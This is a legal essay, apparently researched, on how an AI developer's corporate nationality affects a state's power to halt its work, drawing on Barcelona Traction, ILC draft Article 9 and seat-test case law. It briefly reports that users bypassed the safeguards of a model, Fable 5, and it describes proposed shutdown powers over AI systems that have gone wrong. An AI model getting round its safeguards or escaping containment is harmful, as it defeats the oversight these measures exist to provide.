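# Corporate nationality when an AI developer reincorporates, moves its headquarters or spins off a foreign company

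## What a company's nationality is and why a halt order depends on it

Corporate nationality is the legal tie that makes a company the national of a state, much as citizenship does for a person. A state may regulate almost anyone within its own territory, whatever their nationality. Nationality matters mainly for conduct abroad, where a state's strongest claim to regulate is over its own nationals.

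During 2026, American legislators, a governor and a leading developer all proposed powers to stop dangerous AI work by a binding order (a halt order). A developer that wanted to continue could re-register in another country, send its executives there, or place its research in a foreign company. Its home state (the state whose national it was before the move, and which orders the halt) would then have to establish whether the developer was still its national. The answer can depend on which legal test the state applies.

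### How a company comes to have a nationality

A company comes into existence when its founders file documents with a registry. The law of that place then treats the company as a person separate from them, able to own property, hire staff and owe a fine. In the United States the registry belongs to one of the fifty states, most often Delaware for large firms. The nationality that follows from registration is still American, because Delaware is not a state under international law.

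International law recognizes companies as national law creates them, but it has no agreed rule for deciding their nationality. *Extraterritorial Jurisdiction as a tool for improving the Human Rights Accountability* (De Schutter, 2006), a background paper for a United Nations inquiry into business and human rights, quotes a Council of Europe expert committee that could not identify any established criteria in 1990. Each state sets its own test by statute, and other states can dispute that test.

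De Schutter does not think this is hopeless, because states also decide for themselves which people are their citizens, and international law has worked out when other states must respect those decisions. For companies, De Schutter would have other states accept any of the traditional links: the place of incorporation, the registered main office or the principal place of business. A state should not be able to claim a foreign company merely because the shareholders are its own nationals, though De Schutter concedes that later developments have put this rule in some doubt.

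Most of the law on corporate nationality relies on three tests. Under the incorporation test, a company is a national of the state under whose law it incorporated. Under the seat test, it is a national of the state from which its managers run it, even if its registered office (the official address in the company register, which may have no staff) is elsewhere. Under the control test, it takes the nationality of those who own or direct it.

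A state can use different tests of nationality for different purposes, as the United States does. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act uses the incorporation test when it forbids a "United States person" to pay bribes abroad, since the term covers any corporation organised under American law. American sanctions on Cuba also bind foreign companies that Americans own or control. De Schutter reports that American tax practice has sometimes relied on control, and cites California's method of taxing a multinational group on its combined worldwide income. That example is weakened by a point De Schutter concedes in a footnote, that a state can add up a group's income without treating the foreign subsidiaries as American.

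Court jurisdiction depends on a different test. In the European Union, a claimant can generally sue a company where it has its statutory seat, central administration or principal place of business, which may be in three different countries. For diplomatic protection, which is a state's claim against another state for a wrong done to its national, the International Court of Justice declined to use the shareholders' nationality in its 1970 Barcelona Traction judgment.

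The tests of nationality differ for sensible reasons. A tax authority wants revenue, and would lose much of it if a company could change its nationality just by registering elsewhere. A sanctions office is concerned with who receives the money. A lawyer whose client asks what nationality a company has must therefore ask what purpose the client has in mind.

A statute creating halt orders would need to define a company's nationality, and legislators could use any of the three tests. If breaching an order carried criminal penalties, then on the Council of Europe committee's view the legislature would have to state unequivocally which standard makes a company a national. Other states might still not accept that standard.

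### Making rules and enforcing them

A halt order relies, to different degrees, on two powers that lawyers call jurisdiction. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's power under international law to make rules for particular persons or conduct. Enforcement jurisdiction is its power to compel compliance, for example by seizing servers or arresting an executive. A state may not use this second power in another country without that country's consent.

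The usual authority for the distinction is the *Lotus* case, decided in 1927 by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Istanbul, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch and charged him with involuntary manslaughter. France objected, and the court found for Turkey. It held that a state may not exercise "its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule permits it, but it left states wide discretion to apply their laws, in their own courts, to events elsewhere.

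De Schutter calls the Lotus case a weak precedent for the broad discretion that a government lawyer might cite to defend a halt order. The criticism is fair, because the judges did not need to state that discretion so broadly to decide the case. The victims were Turkish, and the collision had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which the law treated as Turkish territory. Lawyers still disagree about whether a state needs a recognised ground before it makes rules for conduct abroad. Some insist on one and require the state to use it reasonably. Others accept any reasonable link between the state and the situation, and a more permissive school would leave states free until they interfere in another state's internal affairs. A careful government will want a ground that satisfies the strictest of these views.

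Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own nationals' conduct anywhere. De Schutter, who uses the older name "active personality", considers it the firmest basis for rules that reach abroad, and applies it to companies as well as people. The principle has two traditional justifications. The first is that states have often refused to extradite their nationals, so they ought to be able to punish them at home for what they did elsewhere. The second is that a state should not have to tolerate its nationals doing abroad what it forbids at home as a serious wrong. The extradition argument is, if anything, stronger for companies, because they cannot be extradited at all.

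De Schutter was writing about corporate human rights abuses, where the home state upholds standards that usually bind the other country too. A halt order is different, because AI research that the United States has halted may be lawful, and even welcome, in the country where it resumes. Many states limit their nationality-based criminal law to acts that are offences in both countries, a condition called double criminality. A halt order with that condition would be useless against a developer that moved to a country where the research is lawful. The home state would have to assert the nationality principle without the condition, and the Council of Europe committee observed that disputes over such assertions frequently involve companies that states regard as "their own".

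The other recognised grounds fit a halt order less well:

- **Effects.** A state may regulate foreign conduct that has a substantial, direct and foreseeable effect on its territory. American courts built this doctrine in competition cases, starting with a 1945 judgment against the aluminium producer Alcoa, and De Schutter advises great care in using it elsewhere. A cyberattack launched from abroad would qualify easily. A training run that has so far produced nothing but a file on a foreign server is a harder case, because the harm is still a forecast.
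- **Protection of the state.** A state may act against threats from abroad to its fundamental interests, security among them. For a halt order this is probably the best of the alternatives, but states do not agree on what those interests are.
- **Universality.** Any state may punish piracy, genocide and a few other crimes. AI development is not on the list.

### What a halt order might look like

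On 15 October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and would itself be subject to a halt power, wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that the government should be able to ask a court to block a model when a review finds a serious risk. Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*, reported that a company spokesperson had confirmed the letter was authentic. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*, independent evaluators would report risks to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court for a pause if they saw a near-term risk of catastrophe. The judge could then forbid the company to release the model, use it internally or work on it further. OpenAI sent Newsom its own recommendations five days later and did not support court orders of this kind.

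Newsom's expert panel went further. Its recommendations, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. The Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the proposed shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. In Congress, a proposed bill described in Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown.

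The question of nationality comes from the last item in Anthropic's list, further work. A ban on release applies wherever the customers are, but a ban on further work has to reach the people and computers doing it, and both can leave the jurisdiction. California could halt work in San Francisco because it takes place there, regardless of who owns the company or where it is registered. The federal government could likewise halt work at any data centre on American soil.

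Suppose the research team then moves to another country and rents its computing there. If the developer is still an American national, the United States can still forbid the work, and the developer breaks American law by continuing. If it is not, the United States must base its order on the work's effects in the United States or on national security, and should expect its jurisdiction to be disputed. Even if the developer is still American, US officials cannot enter the foreign data centre and shut it down. They can fine the company and collect from any assets it has left behind, or prosecute an executive who returns. Nationality gives the home state the right to order a halt, but its ability to penalise disobedience depends on the territory, assets and people still within its reach.

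The United States has already used a narrower power. According to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026), it ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to disable all foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, after officials learned that users could bypass the safeguards of one of them, Fable 5. The Commerce Department later lifted the order. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* called it the first time the administration had made an AI company restrict access to a model, and argued that the government could also forbid companies to fully automate AI development. That may be true, but the June order was an easy case for jurisdiction because it went to an American company in America. It took effect abroad only because that company controlled who could log in.

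### Laws that follow the market

Some laws apply to a company because of where its customers are, whatever its nationality. The main example in AI is the European Union's AI Act. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) explains that developers from outside the Union must comply if they want access to its market. It gives the example that if OpenAI trained a model on a pirate website operated in Ukraine, it could not sell its services in the EU. This overstates one detail, since the copyright measures the paper describes come from a code of practice that it acknowledges is voluntary, and the binding duties are in the Act, but the principle is correct. European competition law has worked in a similar way since at least 1971, when the European Court of Justice applied it to an agreement with a firm from outside the Community because the agreement operated inside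 the common market.

A law of this type applies equally to a Delaware corporation and to a developer that has re-registered abroad. Its weakness is that exclusion from a market, though a heavy penalty for a company that sells there, is a light one for a company that has decided to sell only after finishing its research, which is what a halt order is meant to stop.

### The example company

The rules are easier to compare when applied to one example company, an AI developer incorporated in Delaware. Its board and executives run it from San Francisco, and 3,200 of its 4,000 staff (80%) work in California. US persons hold 70% of the shares, but the largest of them holds 12%. A Gulf state's investment fund is the largest single shareholder, with 20%, and investors from other countries hold the remaining 10%. On 1 March the United States issues a halt order against the company's development work.

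The company has three moves open to it, each involving a foreign country, State F.

In Move 1, the company reincorporates, which means it changes the state under whose law it exists. It becomes a State F corporation, but the same people still run it from San Francisco. In Move 2, it moves its headquarters. Its board and executives relocate to State F, but it remains a Delaware corporation. Move 3 is a spin-off, which means placing part of a business in a separate company and giving up some or all of the shares. The company puts a research unit into a new State F company, keeps 49% of the shares, and gives the other 51% to its own shareholders in proportion to their holdings. The company can also combine Moves 1 and 2.

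| | Law it exists under | Where its managers run it | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any move | Delaware | San Francisco | US persons 70%, Gulf fund 20%, others 10% |
| Move 1 | State F | San Francisco | Unchanged |
| Move 2 | Delaware | State F | Unchanged |
| Moves 1 and 2 together | State F | State F | Unchanged |
| Move 3, the new company | State F | Wherever its own managers sit | The Delaware company 49%, US persons 35.7%, Gulf fund 10.2%, others 5.1% |

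Before any move, the company is American under the incorporation and seat tests. It is also American under the control test if a 70% stake spread among many American investors counts as control, which is open to argument because the largest single holder is a foreign government's fund. Move 1 changes only the result of the incorporation test, and Move 2 only that of the seat test. In Move 3 the old company remains American, but the nationality of the new company is harder to settle because it has the same investors and has never been incorporated in the United States. Moves 1 and 2 leave the 3,200 California employees where they are, and the halt order binds their work for as long as they stay there, whatever the company's nationality.

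## The incorporation test and the Barcelona Traction judgment

In Move 1, the example company gives up its Delaware incorporation but keeps its managers, staff and shareholders. Whether it stops being American depends on how much weight international law gives to incorporation. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970), which decided a Belgian claim against Spain. The case was about diplomatic protection, but lawyers often cite it for the wider rule that a company has the nationality of the state that incorporated it. If this wider rule is right, a developer can give up its American nationality simply by reincorporating in another country.

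### A Canadian company with Belgian shareholders

Barcelona Traction began in Toronto in 1911 as a holding company, a company that owns shares in other companies and does little business itself. Its subsidiaries, three of them Canadian and the others Spanish, produced and sold electricity in Catalonia. By the time the Spanish Civil War began, they supplied most of the region's electricity. After the First World War, most of Barcelona Traction's shares passed to Belgians, chiefly the company Sidro.

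Belgium and Spain disputed exactly how much of the company Belgians owned, and the court never had to settle the point. Dugard (2003) gives an estimate of 88% in *Fourth report on diplomatic protection*, a study for the United Nations. Belgium gave the same figure, counting 1,588,130 of the 1,798,854 shares as Belgian in June 1962, when it filed its claim. Spain replied that Belgium had not proved this, partly because American nominees (people who hold shares in their own names for someone else) had held large blocks of the shares since the Second World War.

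Barcelona Traction had borrowed in sterling, and from 1940 the Spanish authorities refused it the foreign currency to pay the interest. In February 1948 three Spaniards who had recently bought some of the bonds asked a court in Reus to declare the company bankrupt, which it did three days later. Officials dismissed the senior managers of two subsidiaries. The bankruptcy trustees later obtained orders cancelling the subsidiaries' shares held abroad and moving the head offices of two Canadian subsidiaries from Toronto to Barcelona. In January 1952 the trustees sold the business at auction to a new Spanish company.

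Belgium alleged that the bankruptcy was a device to transfer the business to a Spanish financial group. It said the buyer took on the bond debt and paid about $250,000 in cash for a business with a net value of about $88.6 million. Belgium claimed 88% of that value, about $78 million, for the Belgian shareholders.

Canada began protesting to Spain in 1948 and proposed arbitration, but by 1955 it had left the matter to private negotiation. Belgium took the case to the International Court of Justice in 1958, withdrew it for settlement talks, and filed again when the talks failed. By Spain's count, Spanish judges had by then made 2,736 orders in the affair.

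### Why Belgium lost

The court rejected Belgium's claim by fifteen votes to one without deciding whether Spain had acted unlawfully. If Spain had wronged anyone, it had wronged a Canadian company, and Belgium had no right to claim on that company's behalf.

International law has no rules of its own on the relations between a company and its shareholders, so the court relied on the rules that national legal systems generally share. Under those rules, the company's assets belong to the company, not its shareholders. Someone who wrongs the company may cost the shareholders a great deal of money, but infringes only the company's rights. The court compared shareholders with creditors, who also lose money when a third party ruins their debtor but cannot sue for it. Shareholders do have some rights of their own, such as voting at meetings and receiving a declared dividend, but Belgium had not based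 its case on those.

Belgium argued that the shareholders were the economic reality behind the company. The court did not deny that they had suffered, but its answer was partly practical. If shareholders' states could bring claims, the owner of 1% of the shares would have as good a case for protection as the owner of 90%. Shares in international companies are widely scattered and often change hands, so several governments might pursue the same injury. A state that had already settled with the company's government could then face a new demand from a shareholder's government.

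The court also thought the result fair. People who form a company abroad usually want a tax or other advantage, and they can reasonably bear the accompanying risk that a foreign government will decide whether to protect their investment. A developer considering Move 1 would face the same trade-off.

The court accepted that the shareholders' state might act once a company had legally ceased to exist. It left open what should happen if the state of incorporation was the wrongdoer. Neither situation applied to Barcelona Traction, which was in receivership in Canada but still existed, and Canada remained free to protect it.

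### Paragraphs 70 and 71

Lawyers cite the judgment for the rule in paragraph 70 that the right to protect a company belongs to the state under whose law it is incorporated and in whose territory it has its registered office. These are formally two requirements, but most states oblige their companies to keep a domestic registered office, so a company that meets one nearly always meets the other.

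The court acknowledged that some governments will protect a company only if it also has, for example, a headquarters in their territory or a substantial national shareholding. It declined to make such links a legal requirement because, for the protection of companies, "no absolute test of the 'genuine connection' has found general acceptance".

The phrase "genuine connection" refers to the *Nottebohm* case, which the same court decided in 1955. Friedrich Nottebohm, a German who had lived in Guatemala for more than thirty years, became a citizen of Liechtenstein in 1939. Guatemala later seized his property, and Liechtenstein sued. The court held that Liechtenstein could not bring the claim, because Nottebohm had no genuine link with the country. Guatemala therefore did not have to accept his naturalisation as a basis for protection, though the court did not hold it invalid in Liechtenstein.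 In *Barcelona Traction* both sides argued from *Nottebohm*, and the court said briefly that the two cases were not analogous.

Yet in paragraph 71 the court listed Barcelona Traction's links with Canada. The company had been under Canadian law for more than fifty years. It kept its registered office, accounts and share registers there, its board had met there for many years, and the Canadian tax authorities had it on their records. The court found that these links amounted to a "close and permanent connection".

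Dugard understandably calls the court's handling of *Nottebohm* far from satisfactory, since the court did not require a genuine connection and so had no need to find one. According to Dugard, F. A. Mann, who had been one of Belgium's counsel, drew the bold conclusion from paragraph 71 that a state with too weak a connection to a company lacks the capacity to act for it, and that the shareholders' state may then step in.

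On a more cautious reading, which fits the case better, the court listed the company's ties to Canada to support a conclusion that nobody contested, and it never decided what would happen to a company without such ties. Spain had never disputed that the company was Canadian, and Belgium had expressly conceded it. Judges Petrén and Onyeama pointed out in a joint declaration that both sides therefore accepted Canada's right.

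On the day after Move 1, the example company would be close to that undecided case, with a registered office in State F and perhaps nothing else there. State F could cite paragraph 70, and the United States could answer that the court had applied that paragraph to only one company, which had half a century of ties to its state of incorporation.

### Lifting the veil

Lifting the veil means disregarding a company's separate legal personality to reach those behind it. In paragraph 56 the court noted that national courts do this, for example, to stop fraud, to protect a creditor or a purchaser, or to prevent "the evasion of legal requirements or of obligations". In paragraph 57 it observed that judges usually lift the veil for the benefit of outsiders who deal with the company, and only exceptionally for its shareholders. In paragraph 58 it accepted that lifting the veil, as an exceptional measure,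 can play a similar role in international law.

A government lawyer would rely on the words about evasion, which appear to fit exactly a developer that reincorporates a week after a halt order and keeps the same people doing the same work. But the court was summarising what national judges do while deciding whether Belgian shareholders could benefit, and it was not considering a regulator's order. The passage gives the argument respectable support but falls well short of a ruling.

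Even if the argument for lifting the veil succeeded, it would not make a State F corporation American. Lifting the veil exposes the people behind a company, and in the example many of them are Americans whom the United States can regulate anyway. An American court might also hold the new company to the old one's obligations, but that would not change the company's nationality either.

In paragraph 60, the court dealt with a precedent that seemed to help Belgium. During both world wars, governments had looked through companies to their owners to seize enemy property, as the House of Lords had in effect allowed in *Daimler v Continental Tyre* in 1916. The court regarded this as economic warfare, which states had justified by necessity and applied even to companies of their own nationality that had an enemy character. The practice was therefore a poor guide to the ordinary law of diplomatic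 protection.

That reasoning would make it hard for the United States to use the wartime cases to support a halt order. It could argue that dangerous AI is also an emergency, but the wartime measures rested on a state of war and special legislation. A government that wanted similar powers over a developer that had left would need to legislate for them, and other states would not have to treat the emergency as a war.

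### The judges who wanted a real link

The judges agreed less than the vote of fifteen to one suggests. Dugard counts eight separate opinions among the sixteen judges, five of which supported a right for the shareholders' state. Four judges (Fitzmaurice, Jessup, Padilla Nervo and Gros) thought the genuine link requirement from *Nottebohm* was relevant to companies as well as people.

Gros and Padilla Nervo had different concerns. Gros wanted the right to claim to go to the state whose economy had actually suffered. Requiring a real link appealed to him because it would tie that right to where the investment came from. Padilla Nervo was more concerned for the poorer states that receive investment and that powerful financial groups might bully. He opposed claims by the shareholders' state even where the company's own state had done the damage. Requiring a real link would have suited him because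 it would leave some companies with no foreign government to press their claims.

In *Separate Opinion of Judge Jessup*, the American judge gave the fullest argument. He agreed that Belgium had to lose but disagreed with the majority on almost every step. He thought Canada had no right to protect the company because the company's link with Canada was too weak. He also thought Belgium could in principle have claimed for its shareholders, but had not proved that they were Belgian throughout the relevant period.

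Jessup denied that *Nottebohm* had invented the genuine link. The United States and Switzerland had already declined to protect companies on the basis of incorporation alone, and had looked for some further tie, usually share ownership. This practice was especially strong evidence because it went against those governments' own interests. Jessup also drew a parallel with the law of the sea. Shipowners often register vessels in countries with low taxes and light regulation, which critics call flags of convenience, and the 1958 Convention on the High Seas requires a genuine link between a ship and its flag state. Jessup said that a company formed abroad for similar reasons has a "charter of convenience". He argued that other states need not accept the nationality that comes with it, because otherwise a powerful state could attract companies with favourable laws and then press claims for all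 of them.

Jessup then examined who actually ran Barcelona Traction. The important decisions came from people in Britain, the United States, Belgium and Spain, and rarely if ever from Canada. Shareholder meetings in Toronto seemed to be a formality. An English judge who had dealt with the company described London as its financial seat and knew of nothing in Canada beyond a registered office, its staff and the share registers.

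None of this contradicts the majority's list in paragraph 71, because the majority counted the company's legal and administrative ties, while Jessup looked for the people who made its decisions. The example company's ties would be split in the same way after Move 1, with its registers in State F and its decisions made in San Francisco.

Jessup's approach is closer to how businesses work, but it needs much more evidence. He based his own vote on Belgium's failure to prove who owned the shares, even after years of pleadings and 64 public sittings. A regulator with only a few days to stop a training run would probably have worse records.

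A link test could also hurt the United States. After Move 2 the company would still be a Delaware corporation, and at first its 3,200 employees in California would be a strong enough link to the United States. If they later followed the executives abroad, State F might argue that the Delaware charter had itself become one of convenience. The United States would then have to rely on the company's American shareholders. Jessup would accept that link, but a judge who followed Barcelona Traction might not.

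### Article 9 of the 2006 draft articles

The International Law Commission (2006), the United Nations body that drafts statements of international law for governments to consider, tried to settle what the court had left open. Article 9 of its draft articles on diplomatic protection begins with the incorporation test and then makes an exception. Another state replaces the state of incorporation if all of these conditions hold:

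- Nationals of another state or states control the company.
- The company has no substantial business activities in the state where it incorporated.
- Its seat of management and its financial control are both in the same other state.

The state of incorporation keeps the right to claim if any condition fails, or if the managers are in one foreign country and the financial control is in another. The International Law Commission wanted only one state at a time to be able to claim, because the court had warned that competing claims would cause confusion.

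The International Law Commission justified the exception on grounds of policy and fairness. A state with only a tenuous connection to a company will seldom protect it, so giving that state the sole right to do so may leave the company with no protection at all. It would also be unfair to make another state answer to a government with no real stake in the company. The Commission argued that the court in Barcelona Traction had not faced a company incorporated in one state and closely connected with another. It conceded that one could only speculate about what the court would have decided in that case.

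The International Law Commission's reading of paragraph 71 is the part of its argument most open to criticism. The Commission read the paragraph as suggesting that a company needed a close and permanent connection in addition to incorporation and a registered office. The court had found that such a connection existed, which is different from requiring one, and it had said in paragraph 70 that no such test was generally accepted.

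Dugard, the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, had advised against a genuine-link requirement three years earlier. Dugard wrote that the requirement would clearly run counter to the court's reasoning, which assumed that Canada had the right to protect the company. It would also leave many companies that had incorporated abroad for tax reasons with no state to protect them. Timing was another problem, because a link might exist when the company was formed and disappear before the company was injured, or the reverse. Dugard's draft therefore made incorporation the test, with the registered office as an optional addition in brackets.

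Governments seemed content with the Barcelona Traction rule. When fifteen delegates discussed it in the General Assembly's legal committee in 2002, only Germany's suggested reconsidering it. Dugard regretted that all but one of the fifteen came from developed states, though he doubted that developing states would be keener on a rule that gave foreign shareholders more protection.

Article 9 answers part of this criticism. It does not leave a company without a protector, because the right to protect it passes to another state only when that state has both the management and the financial control. The exception is also narrow, and Barcelona Traction itself would probably not have met the conditions. Foreigners controlled the company and its business was in Spain, but on Jessup's evidence its management was spread over several countries, so no single state could have replaced Canada. The Commission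 can fairly be criticized for presenting Article 9, a proposal for improving the law, partly as a reading of the judgment. Draft articles are not a treaty, and a state that prefers the plain incorporation test can say so.

### From protecting a company to regulating it

A halt order is an exercise of prescriptive jurisdiction, while Barcelona Traction and Article 9 concern diplomatic protection. To rely on them against a halt order, the developer or State F must show that the state entitled to protect a company is also the only state that may regulate it as a national.

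One argument for that inference is that both branches of law use the word "nationality". A state's authority over its nationals abroad and its right to protect them come from the same tie, so it would be odd for a company to count as American when the United States gives it orders but not when it needs protection. The court's preference for certainty also applies to regulation. Anyone can look up where a company incorporated, whereas its place of management may be uncertain and its shareholders may change daily. If several states could claim the same company as a national, they might give it conflicting orders.

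The inference has support in the United States. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes restatements of the law that American courts often cite. Section 213 of its *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law* (1987) gives a corporation the nationality of the state under whose laws it is organised, for the purposes of international law generally. Under section 414, a state may not ordinarily regulate a foreign corporation on the ground that the state's nationals own or control it. State F's lawyers could cite both sections to the State Department.

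The United States would respond by citing an exception in section 414 that allows a state, in exceptional cases, to direct orders to a foreign affiliate of one of its companies. The factors include whether the regulation is essential to a major national interest, whether it can work only if it also covers foreign subsidiaries, and whether it conflicts with the law where the subsidiary is established. The first two factors would favor a halt order, but the third would weigh against it if State F welcomed the research. The exception also fits a foreign subsidiary with an American parent much better than it fits Move 1, after which the group's top company is itself foreign and its American shareholders are dispersed.

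The institute's later *Restatement (Fourth)* (2018) recognises the nationality principle, which it calls active personality, in section 410. That helps the United States only if the company is still American, and section 410 contains no test for deciding whether it is.

The case against the inference is stronger. The court expressly confined itself to diplomatic protection in paragraph 70, and Article 9 opens with the same limitation. Jessup pointed out that no single test of corporate nationality serves all purposes, and the majority did not disagree.

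Belgium also argued that the Reus court had no jurisdiction under international law to declare Barcelona Traction bankrupt, since it was a Canadian company with no office, property or business of its own in Spain. Belgium objected too that the Spanish authorities had tried to turn two Canadian subsidiaries into Spanish companies. A ruling on these points would have helped clarify which states may regulate a company, but the International Court of Justice declined to examine them because it had found that Belgium could not bring the claim.

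The reasons for having a single protector also do not apply well to regulation. Protection leads to a demand for money, and a state that has injured one company should not have to negotiate with several governments. Regulation does not need to be limited to one state in this way. A German engineer working in Texas must obey Texan law, and Germany may also regulate the engineer as a German citizen. When such claims conflict, states limit how far they press them, without first deciding that only one state has any authority.

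Jessup argued that if governments could lift the corporate veil to regulate a company, they should also lift it when deciding which state might protect the company. States were already extending their authority over foreign companies, notably in American competition law, whose approach at least six other countries had accepted. The majority refused to widen protection and did nothing to narrow regulation, so the 1970 judgment left the two powers with different limits.

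American competition cases rely on the effects doctrine, so they do not prove that a state may treat a foreign company as its own national. Jessup also cited a New York City bar committee, which had concluded in 1966 that applying American securities law to foreign corporations violated international law if they neither listed nor publicly offered shares in the United States.

Treaties give more direct evidence that states do not confine regulation to companies they have incorporated. De Schutter cites the convention against the financing of terrorism. It requires each party to make a company liable when its managers commit an offence, if the company is "located in its territory or organized under its laws". The rule therefore covers a company located in the territory even if it was incorporated abroad. A sceptic could reply that a state already has authority over companies located in its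 territory, and that states which join a treaty have consented to its rules.

A 2002 European Union measure goes further, requiring member states to establish jurisdiction over terrorist offences committed for the benefit of a company established in their territory. But when the European Commission reviewed the measure in 2004, it found that only Austria had expressly written this requirement into its law and that Ireland was about to do so.

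Even in diplomatic protection, states have often agreed to depart from the incorporation test. Dugard reports that agreements settling claims in bulk after 1970 relied more often on headquarters, control or shareholding than on incorporation alone. In 1989 a chamber of the court heard an American claim over damage to an Italian company wholly owned by two American companies, probably because a treaty between the United States and Italy protected such investors. These examples all depend on agreement, and State F will not have agreed to an American halt order.

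In his 1964 Hague lectures on jurisdiction, Mann argued that a state's power to legislate depends on how close and substantial its contact with the facts is. On this view, nationality is one contact among several. After Move 1, the United States could point to the company's managers, its staff and most of its investors, and a tribunal that followed Mann would weigh these against the company's registration in State F. The new charter would not settle the outcome, which would be less predictable than under an incorporation test.

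Barcelona Traction is best read as supporting a state's claim to regulate the companies it has incorporated, while leaving undecided whether another state may also treat them as its nationals. Congress could therefore define an American company, for the purposes of a halt order, as one managed from the United States. The judgment would not make that definition unlawful or oblige State F to accept it, so American diplomats would have to defend it as a reasonable use of the seat test.

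The United States should not rely on *Nottebohm* to show that the company is American. If State F's connection with the company is too weak to deserve recognition, State F's claim fails, but the United States would still need a positive reason for calling the company American. Guatemala did not have to treat Nottebohm as a Liechtenstein national, but he did not become Guatemalan as a result.

### The two rules applied to the example company

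The table shows the result of each move under the plain incorporation test and under Article 9. Both are rules of diplomatic protection, so they determine which state may bring a claim on the company's behalf. They are relevant to the halt order only if a court or government also applies them to regulation.

| | Incorporation alone | Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | State F | United States, if the company has no substantial business in State F and its financial control is in the United States |
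| Move 2 | United States | United States |
| Moves 1 and 2 together | State F | State F |
| Move 3, the new company | State F | State F, if its research there is substantial |

If incorporation alone determines nationality, the company stops being American on the day Move 1 takes effect, although its managers are still in San Francisco and Americans still own 70% of its shares. The International Law Commission even regards a company that reincorporates abroad as a new legal person.

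Article 9 gives a different result for Move 1 if State F holds only the registration. Nationals of other states control the company, it does no substantial business in State F, and its managers run it from San Francisco. Its financial control must also be in the United States, and 70% American ownership and a finance department in San Francisco suggest that it is. State F might reply that the largest shareholder is the Gulf fund, with 20%, and that no American holds more than 12%. If a tribunal placed financial control in the Gulf, management and financial control would be in different countries, and the company would have State F's nationality.

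Move 2 leaves the company American under both rules. It is still a Delaware corporation, and the Article 9 exception cannot apply while it has 3,200 employees in California. Moves 1 and 2 together make the company a national of State F under both rules. Its seat of management is then in the state where it is incorporated, so Article 9 cannot give it another nationality, however many Americans own shares.

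Article 9 would help the United States less than these results suggest. If the company makes Move 1 and does no business in State F, most of its work is still in California, where the halt order binds it anyway. Once it builds a substantial laboratory in State F, it has substantial business there and Article 9 makes it a national of State F. The exception would matter mainly if the company incorporated in State F, kept its managers in San Francisco and put its researchers in a third country. The United States would then need to claim the company as its national, because the work would be outside US territory, and Article 9 would allow that claim.

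## The seat test and how a headquarters is located

Under the seat test, the place of management alone decides a company's nationality, whereas in Article 9 it matters only as part of an exception. Move 2 therefore makes the example company a national of State F only if its board and executives actually run it from there, and courts disagree about which facts prove that.

### The real-seat doctrine

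Under the seat test, also called the real-seat doctrine, a company's internal affairs, such as how much capital it needs and who is liable for its debts, come under the law of the place where its managers actually run it. Courts and legal scholars in France, Belgium and Germany developed the test in the nineteenth century, when some founders were registering companies in a neighbouring country with looser rules while doing all their business at home. A Belgian statute of 1873 applied Belgian law to any company with its principal establishment in Belgium, even one formed abroad.

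The seat test was meant to stop founders from choosing the law of a country where their company did nothing. Lenders, small shareholders and employees could then rely on the rules of the country where they dealt with the company. *Centros and European Company Law*, an article from the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), gives a less flattering explanation, that the test protected national laws from competing with each other. American states, which use the incorporation test among themselves, have long competed in this way, and *Company Incorporations in the EU* (2005) calls Delaware the acknowledged winner.

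According to *End of the Real Seat Theory (Sitztheorie)*, the German Federal Court of Justice penalized mismatches between seat and place of incorporation until 2002. It denied legal capacity to a foreign company that moved its administration to Germany, unless the company incorporated again under German law. Without legal capacity, the company could neither sue nor be sued in a German court. The rule was judge-made, and some German scholars opposed it.

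Non-recognition would hardly help a government enforce a halt order against a developer, because a state cannot easily fine a company that it treats as non-existent. It can still pursue the people who act in the company's name. The doctrine is more useful as a method for identifying the country from which a company is run.

### What courts look at

German courts have used much the same formula since 1986. The seat is where the managers turn the company's fundamental decisions into day-to-day acts of business. If the directors vote in a Zurich hotel and an executive team in Munich carries out the decision, the seat is in Munich. The location of the factories is not decisive.

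French courts locate a company's real seat where its governing bodies and central administration work. They treat the registered office as the real seat unless someone shows that the real seat is elsewhere. Under Article 1837 of the French Civil Code, outsiders may rely on the registered office, but the company may not rely on it against them if its real seat is elsewhere.

British courts developed a similar test for tax. De Beers, a diamond company incorporated in the Cape Colony, had its mines, head office and shareholder meetings in South Africa, but most of its directors lived in London and made the important decisions there. In *De Beers v Howe* (1906), the House of Lords held that a company resides "where the central management and control actually abides", which for De Beers was London. Since 1988, a company that incorporates in the United Kingdom has generally been resident there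 as well, wherever its directors meet.

The British test usually places a company where its board meets, provided that the board makes the decisions. In *Unit Construction v Bullock* (1959), three Kenyan subsidiaries had local directors and articles that required board meetings outside Britain. The directors let the parent company in London make the decisions, however, so the House of Lords held that the subsidiaries were resident in Britain. In *Wood v Holden* (2006), a Dutch company's managing director in Amsterdam followed a tax plan that accountants in Britain had designed. The Court of Appeal held that the company was resident in the Netherlands because its director had taken advice but still made the decisions.

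The American equivalent comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010). Two Californians had sued the car rental company Hertz in a California court over wages, and Hertz wanted to move the case to a federal court. It could do so only if it was not a citizen of California. By statute, a corporation is a citizen of both the state where it incorporated and the state where it has its principal place of business.

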